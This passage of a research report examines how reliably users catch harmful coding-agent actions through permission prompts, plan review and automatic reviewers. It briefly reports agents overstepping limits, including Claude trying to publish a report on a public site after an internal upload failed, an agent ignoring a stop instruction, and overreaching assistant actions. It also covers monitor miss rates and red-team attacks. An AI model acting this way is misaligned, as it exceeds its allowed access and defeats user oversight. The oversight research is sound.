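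The same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman et al., 2026), reports that practitioners were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, and evidence beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. So maintainers may have glanced at some of the unreviewed pull requests and decided they weren't worth the time.

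Reviewers' statements about their behaviour may describe the standard they aim for rather than what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

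### Do people who distrust AI check more?

Stack Overflow changed its question about trust in AI output between its 2025 and 2026 general surveys, so the sudden rise in trust they seem to show may be misleading. According to the *Developer Survey 2026*, which had 30,903 responses, 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. In the *Developer Survey 2025*, the answers ranged from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and 33% chose one of the two trusting answers while 46% chose a distrustful one.

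Most of the 2026 answers attached conditions to trust. The most popular (48.0%) was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which somebody who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could have chosen without changing their mind. Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. Both surveys also asked a similar question about whether people viewed AI tools favourably, and the share who did rose only from 60% to 62%, so it is unlikely that trust nearly tripled.

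The sample also isn't random, as Our World in Data notes, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents (14,304) answered the trust question.

Neither survey's trust question measures how much people check. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) comes closer, although Sonar sells code-checking tools and benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,149 developers, of whom 96% did not fully trust AI code to be correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). At least 48% of the developers therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. The contrast is a little exaggerated, because Sonar counted developers as fully trusting AI code or always checking it only if they completely agreed with the relevant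 statement.

Sonar's totals don't show whether the most distrustful developers check the most. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, suggests that they might. Only 25.0% said they read every line of AI code before running it. Those who reported reading more carefully were much less likely to say they accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also less often reported accepting code that turned out to have a bug (−0.53). These answers all came from the same questionnaire, so people who like to think of themselves as careful could have produced much of this pattern. Refusing to judge code by its appearance is also only one part of distrust.

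Observed behaviour gives less reason for confidence. Most of the engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet in the coding sessions, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request, and only two, without a hint, noticed a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. Experienced participants showed the same gap between concern and behaviour. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully also often approve an agent's actions without close review. A company can't treat its users' distrust of AI as evidence that they will catch an agent's mistakes.

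## Checking under time pressure

People often use "time pressure" to mean a deadline, a high rate of requests or divided attention, but these problems have different remedies. Suppose the programmer with the invoicing website has to put her PDF button online by five o'clock. Her agent might also ask for approval every ten seconds, which would be a problem even without the deadline. If two more agents are working on other jobs, she has to divide her attention, even if each of them rarely asks for anything. Moving the deadline to tomorrow wouldn't reduce the number of prompts, and she could still forget what the third agent was doing if there were fewer of them.

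Developers mostly talk about deadlines and the volume of requests. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied said they gave up on information about an agent's actions because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons (events where people build software in a very short time), participants who liked to take AI code in small, reviewable pieces accepted larger pieces under pressure and scrutinised them less. Reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt pressure to review faster than before, partly from the volume of code and partly from the people who wrote it. One reviewer said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

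*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a common guideline that nobody should review code faster than 200 lines an hour. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute. At that rate, an agent takes less than a minute and a half to write code that, under the guideline, should take at least an hour to review.

All this makes it likely that people check less when they are rushed, but it doesn't measure how many more faults they miss.

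### Web applications in one hour or four

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. They gave half the developers one hour and the other half four hours.

The researchers wanted to measure how much of the work people handed to AI. They recorded each developer's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and used language models to turn the recording into a list of steps and pick out the ones done with AI. For each of those, a model estimated the steps an average person would have needed without AI. If *n* is the number of steps the developer actually took and *m* is the number the whole job would have taken without AI, then

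offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Suppose a developer took 100 steps, 10 of them with AI, and those 10 would have taken 60 steps by hand. Then *m* is 90 + 60 = 150, and the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

The one-hour group's average score was 0.451, about 46% higher than the four-hour group's 0.308 (p = 0.018), although the paper's abstract gives the difference as 43%. Both groups used AI in about the same number of steps (17 and 18), so the one-hour group probably handed over more work each time. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group.

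The score doesn't measure checking, so a difference in scores doesn't show that the hurried developers checked less. If the developer in the example added 30 steps, her score would fall to 50/180, or 0.28, whether she spent them on careful testing or on choosing colours. The figures on reuse don't measure checking either, because the researchers' instructions allowed the model to label output as reused even if the developer verified it afterwards. Output counted as "rejected" if it left no clear trace in the later steps, whether or not the developer had found anything wrong with it.

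Afterwards, participants answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Those with higher offloading scores did slightly worse (correlation −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of people who relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but excluding people who don't fit a trend will make it look stronger. Some of the excluded people said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so people can rely heavily on AI and still learn.

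The experiment is also weaker evidence about deadlines than it appears. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and tested whether their score would detect the increase. Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, showed no statistically significant difference. The experiment also included no planted faults, so it can't measure how often participants catch them.

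### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

A medical experiment comes closer to measuring what people miss. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half of the images but with large errors on many of the others.

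The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case as automation bias if an expert answered correctly alone and then changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
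| Average error on all images, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in about 7% of estimates both with and without the countdown, but with so few cases the true difference could be around four percentage points in either direction. The 7% is a share of all 280 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it is not the chance that an expert follows wrong advice. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without AI.

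Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the average error in these cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. However, each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. The increase in reliance on the AI is better supported (p < 0.01). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, uses a statistical model to estimate that the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

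For software, the most useful result is that people relied more on the AI when they had less time. The 7% figure doesn't apply to software, because a user has to approve or refuse a command and can't move halfway towards the AI's answer, as a pathologist can with a percentage. Users also often have no opinion about a command until the agent proposes it, whereas the pathologists had judged every image themselves two weeks earlier. Finally, ten seconds is hardly enough to read a change to a program, while brief visual estimates are normal practice for tumour cells.

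Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases to get through, so the countdown in their experiment may not represent a pathologist's normal working day. The experiment tests a deadline for each item, and a queue of waiting requests could affect people differently.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect among members of the public. In the second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when the time ran out, but people could keep working.

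The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw its advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer.

| | Followed wrong or inferior advice | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no timers | – | 86 seconds | 0.66 |
| No AI, timers | – | 44 seconds | 0.51 |
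| Advice first, no timers | 41% | 76 seconds | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timers | 59% | 41 seconds | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 36% | 79 seconds | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timers | 44% | 55 seconds | 0.76 |

When the advice came first, the timers made people much more likely to follow bad recommendations, but their accuracy barely fell because most recommendations were good. A company that tracked only the overall quality of its agents' work could easily miss the same decline in checking.

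People also finished more puzzles when they hurried. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. About 40% of the recommendations were wrong or inferior, and this person would follow roughly 2.6 of those without timers and 6.9 with them. Similarly, a user who approves requests faster may let through more bad ones per hour, because they catch a smaller share and handle more requests.

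When people under time pressure were asked for their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, they followed 44% of the bad recommendations instead of 59%. A shortage of time may make people keep whatever answer they already have. That would also explain why, in an experiment by Cao and colleagues cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people usually relied less on AI when they had less time to revise their own answer. Permission prompts resemble the version where the recommendation comes first, because the agent's proposal is already on the screen when the user starts to think. A code reviewer can get closer to answering first by writing down the cases a change must handle before opening it, but a rushed reviewer may skip this step because it takes time.

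The timers had less effect in the first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When people saw the advice first, they followed 56% of bad recommendations with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect may have been smaller because people who had worked under the timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared. If this also happens at work, one rushed release could make people check less carefully during the quieter days that follow. But the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, which is too short to show how long the habit continues.

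### Higher stakes without a deadline

More time isn't necessarily enough to make people check well. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional disease from 40 images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. There was no deadline. For 24 people, the disease was mild and a bonus of £1.50 depended on reaching 75% accuracy. For the other 28, it was life-threatening and a bonus of £4.50 depended on reaching 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

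Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, but they were no more accurate overall and made more mistakes on the images the AI got wrong. When their unaided diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, the median high-stakes participant kept the correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

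Johnson's published estimates imply almost no relationship between how long people with high stakes deliberated and whether they kept a correct answer, although the paper's summary says they deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer to decide had about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer. For the high-stakes group, the estimates imply an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99, so extra time seems to have stopped helping but not to have done harm. The images that take longest may also be the hardest, so even the low-stakes result doesn't show that deliberation helped people keep correct answers.

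This result complicates the argument that Anthropic's testers would have caught more dangerous commands if their own files had been at risk. Higher stakes may help people who can recognise the danger once they look, as most programmers can with a command that deletes everything. They may help less when users can't easily tell whether the agent is right, because worried users may then trust the agent's judgement over their own. Similarly, programmers spent longer on the silent defects they resolved, but a user who doesn't know which case to test may gain little from another ten minutes.

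### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. Many had started doing this because they didn't want to sit idle while one agent worked. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Participants most often missed errors and requests for clarification, and they sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer.

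Missing a permission prompt is usually harmless because the agent waits. The risk is greater when the user returns to the prompt, because she may have forgotten the task. One interviewee "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" to do in another session. A user in that position may still recognise a dangerous command, but she can't judge whether an ordinary one goes beyond what she asked for. In bypass mode the agent doesn't wait, so a distracted user could notice the damage later.

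Running more agents can also make requests more frequent. If three agents each ask for approval once a minute, the user has 60 seconds to answer three prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to answer the kind of prompt that best helped them refuse unsafe requests. At that pace, three prompts would take about 100 seconds.

A dashboard can reduce some of the burden. Long and colleagues built one that plans the work, shows what each agent is doing and highlights the agents that need attention. Sixteen developers each did one 20-minute coding session with it and one without. With the dashboard, they completed an average of 5.7 of 6 tasks instead of 4.2 and ran 3.3 agents at once at their busiest moment instead of 2.3. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The researchers conclude that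 making agents easier to monitor doesn't by itself make their work easier to verify.

Participants in that experiment chose how many agents to run and didn't have to review any code, so it didn't test how well people check several agents. Drawing attention to a problem may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had explicitly warned them.

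No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the deadline or the number of parallel agents while people approved agent actions. The closest studies cover only part of this question. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the deadline but did not measure approvals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had 12 people check recorded agent runs, all with the same soft limit of five minutes per task. Yan compared designs with different numbers of prompts, but without time pressure. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, but that result was not about how fast the prompts arrived.

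A direct experiment would randomly assign people to supervise one, three or five agents, with or without a deadline, and plant the same harmful actions among the agents' actions in each group. It should also record how many harmless actions people refuse.

### Estimating error when time is short

Nuclear and process industries have long had to estimate how often operators make mistakes under conditions too rare or dangerous to test. They use human reliability analysis, a group of methods for assessing how much people contribute to risk. *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, commissioned by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that there are many of these methods and some industries have developed their own.

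HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, dates from 1985 and is one of the best-known methods for estimating the probability of human error. The analyst chooses the description that best fits the task, and each description has an average probability of failure. She then increases this probability for conditions that make errors more likely. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a guidance note for the oil and gas industry, gives a probability of 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. Time pressure can multiply this by as much as 11. That would give 0.16 × 11 = 1.76, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the analyst would treat failure as certain.

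An analyst using HEART can apply part of the time-pressure effect by judging what proportion of it, *a*, is present. The multiplier is then 1 + (11 − 1)*a*. If she thinks reviewing an agent's code before a deadline involves a tenth of the full time pressure, the multiplier is 2 and the probability of failure is 0.32. Another analyst could watch the same reviewer and judge the proportion to be four tenths, which gives a multiplier of 5 and a probability of 0.80. The choice of task matters just as much. An analyst who considered answering a permission prompt a simple task, with an error probability of 0.02, would get 0.22 under the full time pressure instead of certain failure.

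The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar method, SPAR-H. Under its guidance, the analyst classifies the possible error as one of diagnosis, action or both, and rates the factors that affect performance. She then calculates the probability of error, adjusted for those factors, and accounts for dependence on other errors. This last step would matter for agents too, because a user who has approved a bad plan is probably more likely to approve the actions that carry it out.

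These methods have known weaknesses. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* tries to document where SPAR-H's multipliers come from, and reports that the method's own source documents don't explain this clearly. According to another NRC document, practitioners have been inconsistent, and methods with different assumptions often produce different results. NRC staff have since developed a newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022).

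HEART's starting failure probability of 0.16 also fits the agent experiments badly. It would mean that an unhurried reviewer catches 84% of faults. In experiments that were not designed to put people under time pressure, Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 61% of silent defects unresolved.

Multiplying the error probability also works poorly when people already miss most of what they are looking for. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, a drop of about 70%, but their error probability rose by a factor of only 1.14.

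## How much user oversight a safety case can count on

In the experiments where researchers knew which items were bad, people caught between 13.6% and about 76% of them. A developer can't simply average these rates, because the people checked different things under very different conditions.

| Experiment | Who checked | What they saw | Bad items | Length | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
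| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Shell commands in permission prompts, during a coding task | 1 per session | Over 50 prompts in some sessions | 13.6% |
| Song and colleagues, after a warning | 20 people, mostly with software or AI experience | Descriptions and code of MCP servers | 4 of 13 | One search of the catalogue | 29% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Finished code that passed its checks | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks | Six short tasks | 39% |
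| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | A short description of each request | Half | 12 decisions | 45% |
| Yan, with an automatic reviewer | 44 people outside software | Plain-language descriptions | 7 of 10 | About 11 minutes | 53.9% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | Plain-language descriptions | 7 of 18 | About 11 minutes | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | Commands and the agent's log, under time pressure | About a third | About 10 decisions | About 67% |
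| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 20 volunteers | The same requests, organised around their consequences | Half | 12 decisions | 75.8% |

"Caught" means that people refused the action, identified the malicious server or fixed the defect. Anthropic's testers had the lowest rate, and only they encountered just one bad item while busy with other work. In the four experiments with the highest rates, people did nothing but judge requests, and at least a third of the requests were bad.

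### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous shell command while trying to finish a coding task, possibly after dozens of harmless prompts. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and they had just read examples of what it might do without being asked.

The bad items also differed in kind. Almost nobody would want the testers' dangerous command to run, but some of the overreaching actions in Yan's study were arguably welcome. Participants would probably have refused more than 59.6% of the actions if all seven had been as unpopular as the public post.

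Yan's participants were readier to refuse things in general. They turned down 5.9% of the actions the user had asked for, while Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all prompts. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, can give a rough idea of whether this readiness explains the whole gap. It separates how readily people refuse from how well they can tell harmful items from harmless ones, which it measures as

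*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(share of harmless items refused),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For Yan's participants, *d′* is 0.24 − (−1.56) = 1.80. If Anthropic's testers could tell good from bad equally well and were just more reluctant to refuse, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean that they refused only about 0.2% of harmless prompts, or one in 500. Anthropic hasn't published that figure, but one in 500 would be very low compared with the 3% for ordinary users. Reluctance is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and the testers also found the harmful item harder to recognise, either because it was a shell command or because their minds were on the task. (This pools different people and actions, so it can't do more than suggest an answer.)

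People who had to approve every action by hand caught 59.6% of the overreach actions, so an average of 2.8 of the seven still ran for each person.

### The form of a usable claim

A safety case should state how often a particular kind of user stops a particular kind of action, and under what conditions, because "users review the agent's actions" is too vague to support it. For example, Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that paid testers busy with a coding task refuse a clearly dangerous shell command about 14% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. A developer whose users answer 100 prompts a day should use the 5% figure, even though it is based on few refusals.

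Changing any part of the claim can change the number a lot. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the result depended on the programmer's skill and even more on the kind of fault. A claim about "programmers reviewing code" would leave out both factors.

Users who are good at one check aren't necessarily good at another. In the study by Song and colleagues, the only participant who found all four malicious servers was a developer with a security role and more than five years' experience. But this participant said they checked permission requests only the first few times, then got tired of it and would "just approve everything by default". Nine of the 20 participants said they neglected warnings and permission requests after their first uses, and five habitually turned on automatic approval. Measuring how well these participants choose tools would therefore reveal little about how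 they respond to permission requests.

### What must hold before a catch rate applies

A user can stop a harmful action only if several things are true. A prompt has to appear, it has to show what the action will do, the user needs the skill and time to judge it, and her refusal has to take effect before the harm. The second and third conditions affect the catch rate itself, while the first and last limit how often it matters. Let *p* be the share of harmful actions that cause a prompt, *c* the catch rate for those prompts, and *e* the share of refusals that work in time. Then

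share of harmful actions stopped = *p* × *c* × *e*.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If harmful commands were spread evenly across sessions, and every harmful command in the other sessions caused a prompt, *p* would be 0.75. With a catch rate of 13.6% and refusals that always work, users would stop 10.2% of harmful commands. Standing rules would lower this figure further.

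Many applications run an AI agent's tool calls without the user's approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't specify how an application should get that approval, so each developer decides. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of the 1,714 that could be classified, 638 (37.2%) had a step that holds back a tool call until the user approves it. The other 62.8% had no such step, so the model's request is enough to run any tool that is switched on.

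Some applications have no approval step. NextChat, for example, logs each tool call and sends it straight to the server. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user can't dismiss without choosing, and sends the call only if the user allows it. Most applications (77.2%) let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, which gives some control but no chance to judge a particular action. A fifth had neither an approval step nor these switches.

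These are shares of applications, not of users or tool calls, and a few popular products could account for most use. Majeed and colleagues included only GitHub projects with at least ten stars. About a fifth of the applications were tools for building or testing AI systems, where approval may matter less. A language model did most of the labelling, although it agreed with the researchers on 96.5% of labels in a final sample of 30 applications. The 37.2% figure overstates how often people are asked for approval, because some applications with an approval step let the user choose "always" and never see the prompt again. The study also didn't record whether the prompts were understandable.

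The gap matters more as tools become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis of 177,436 MCP tools. In that analysis, tools that change something outside the model, rather than just read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

When a prompt appears, the user may not understand it. Yan's plain-language prompts hid the technical tool name behind an icon, but programmers often see only a command such as "make clean && make". Users may also not know enough to understand finished code. One participant in the silent-defect experiment said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the tests. Another accepted code because working it out on their own would have taken too long.

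A refusal works reliably when the software can't act without approval, as in ChatMCP. It may not work if it's only another message to the model, like the instruction to stop that failed to save the safety researcher's inbox. The agent may also try another way to reach the same goal. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. A developer who counts refused prompts could therefore overestimate how much harm the refusals prevented, and should count the final outcomes instead.

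### A year of commands

Suppose a programmer's agent runs 100 commands on each of 250 working days, or 25,000 a year. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a rate invented for illustration, the agent runs 2.5 harmful commands a year. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, assuming that every command is checked.

| Who checks every command | Share of harmful commands missed | Harmful commands that run in a year |
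| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, at the average catch rate of 13.6% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| The user, at the 5% found after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 2.4 |
| The automatic reviewer | 11.0% | 0.28 |
| Both, and either can stop the command | 10.4% | 0.26 |

If only 1 in 100,000 commands were harmful, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large, but the ratios between them would stay the same. If harmful commands arrive independently, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 89% when the programmer checks alone at the average rate, and about 24% with the reviewer alone.

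The number of harmful commands the reviewer lets through depends heavily on the kind of harm. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. At 7%, 0.18 harmful commands would run a year. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while strengthening the reviewer, although the reviewer also improved on an unseen set. In the test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, an early version of the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. At that rate, 2.0 harmful commands would run a year, almost as many as with the user alone.

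The last row describes a user who reads everything, including commands the reviewer has already allowed. The study did not test a user who sees only what the reviewer escalates. If the reviewer flagged 0.4% of harmless commands, as in Anthropic's earlier test, such a user would see about 100 harmless commands and 2.2 harmful ones a year. That is roughly two prompts a week, and one in 46 would be harmful instead of one in 10,000. She might well read those prompts carefully.

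But if she can overrule the reviewer, she may mistakenly approve commands it was right to block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. At that rate, she would let 1.9 of the 2.2 flagged commands run, and the total would return to about 2.2 a year, the same as without a reviewer. If she approved 46.1% of them, as people with a reviewer did in Yan's experiment, the total would be 1.3. Letting users overrule the reviewer could therefore remove most of its benefit, so a developer shouldn't claim credit for both checks without measuring how they perform together when users have that power.

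Anthropic limits the problem for some actions. For example, it designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This step might make her reconsider, but the published results don't measure its effect.

### What two safety documents expect of users

Two documents Anthropic published in 2026 discuss the user's role in keeping agents safe. Neither is a full safety case, and other companies may make different assumptions.

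In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says the most direct way for users to stay in control is to choose what Claude can and can't do, by picking its tools and setting permissions for each kind of action. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and presents Plan Mode as an answer. In this mode, Claude Code shows the user its whole plan to edit or approve before it does anything. Anthropic also asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, because Anthropic's defences against prompt injection are not guaranteed to work.

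In the other document, the March article about auto mode, Anthropic wrote that asking for approval by default "keeps users safe", but that people stop paying close attention over time. Users could already avoid the prompts by setting up a sandbox, which Anthropic called safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, or by using bypass mode, which it called unsafe in most situations.

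Both documents recognise that people get tired of prompts, which fits the evidence. They rely more on users setting things up well, but the evidence that users do this is hardly better than the evidence that they check prompts carefully. Most of Song and colleagues' participants picked a malicious server, and many Claude Code users have very broad standing rules. Neither document reports how often users choose tools safely or notice a bad plan. Anthropic's post calls for shared benchmarks of how well agents resist prompt injection and how reliably they reveal uncertainty. A benchmark of how well users check agents would also be useful.

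By August, the company had its 13.6% result but still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems. That advice may be consistent with the result, because someone who knows that the next ten commands could take down a website may read them much more carefully than a tester on their 60th command. But the experiment didn't measure that either, and in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, people who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving more actions without close review. A developer would need separate evidence before claiming that users become reliable reviewers when the stakes are highest.

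### Measures that may earn more credit

A safety case can probably rely most on isolation, because it still works when the user isn't paying attention. If an agent runs in a copy of the project with no passwords and no network access, it can't delete the original or send anything out, whatever the user approves. Engineers can test this directly, without a large user study. The protection is weaker if the agent needs network access or real accounts to do useful work, and it ends when someone copies the agent's work into the live system. Isolation also wouldn't catch mistakes in the work itself, such as the tax error in the invoicing programmer's PDF.

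Undo gives the user more time, because she can catch a mistake after it happens, as long as she can still reverse it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and a way to undo them afterwards. This would work for deleting the old timesheet, if the software kept a copy. It wouldn't work for reading the private messages, which the assistant can't unread, and people may see a public post before the user removes it. If the user doesn't respond during the countdown, the action goes ahead, so a user who is away gets no more protection than in bypass mode. A safety case could credit undo for a particular list of actions, with evidence that recovery works and that users notice the damage in time.

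Reviewing plans looks promising because Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts. But people may follow the agent's preferences even when the decisions are supposed to be theirs. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be favoured, analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen it at most half the time.

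The analysts didn't necessarily make mistakes, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. The result still limits how much a safety case can rely on plan review. An analyst who adopts the agent's choice provides little independent judgement, and might adopt a bad choice too. To measure this, researchers could plant a harmful step in some plans and count how often people remove it. They would also have to check that the agent follows the approved plan, which many developers assume.

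Showing people fewer prompts didn't lead to more refusals in Yan's experiment. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives better support for making prompts clearer, although its conditions were easier than ordinary work. A developer could combine the two by showing fewer easy prompts and using the time saved to explain the rest better.

Agents can also choose when to ask the user for input. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. These questions help only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, so they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

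For code review, Dissanayake and colleagues propose software that explains what passing checks do and don't establish and highlights requirements that no test has covered. In the billing task, it might have shown that no test included a refund. The proposal is aimed at the most common failure in their experiment, never examining the relevant risk. They haven't tested the idea, and the software would need to identify untested requirements correctly to be useful.

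Planted test prompts would provide the missing evidence about users in ordinary work. A company could occasionally replace the text of a real prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in its study, and ensure that approving it runs nothing harmful. For a catch rate near 50%, about 96 independent tests would give a margin of error of ten percentage points. A company with 1,000 users could run that many tests in a week or two without testing anyone twice. It would learn little about any individual user, who might see only a few tests a year.

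The tests would also change what they measure. With 2.5 harmful commands a year, one test a month would make bad prompts almost six times as common, so people might pay more attention. That would help as long as the tests continued, but the measured rate wouldn't apply to a company that didn't run them. Users might also learn to recognise the tests, or assume that every alarming command is one. Varying the commands would reduce that problem. The results should also include how many harmless prompts people refuse.

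### Should approval be compulsory?

In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic argued that requiring humans to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber). It said the focus should instead be on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene, and called for new ways to monitor agents after release.

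Approving every command can take more time than people expect. At the eight seconds per prompt that Yan's participants took, 25,000 prompts would occupy a user for about 55 hours a year. In the invented example, a user who checked every command alongside the automatic reviewer would prevent about 0.014 extra harmful commands a year, which is nearly 4,000 hours of checking for each one prevented.

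This calculation assumes that the commands are clearly dangerous and the reviewer is good, which favours Anthropic's argument. A user may add much more when the question is whether she wanted an action at all. Without an approval step or another check, all of the overreaching actions in Yan's experiment would have run. There is also no measured catch rate for the alternative, in which people monitor an agent and step in, and developers in interviews rarely followed what an agent was doing.

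Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. A safety case gives users much the same role when it relies on them to catch what other safeguards miss.

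The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behavior, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely with a button or similar control. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They give people the final say even when an automatic check might make fewer mistakes on average, which matters for decisions that affect someone's rights and that a person should be able to overturn.

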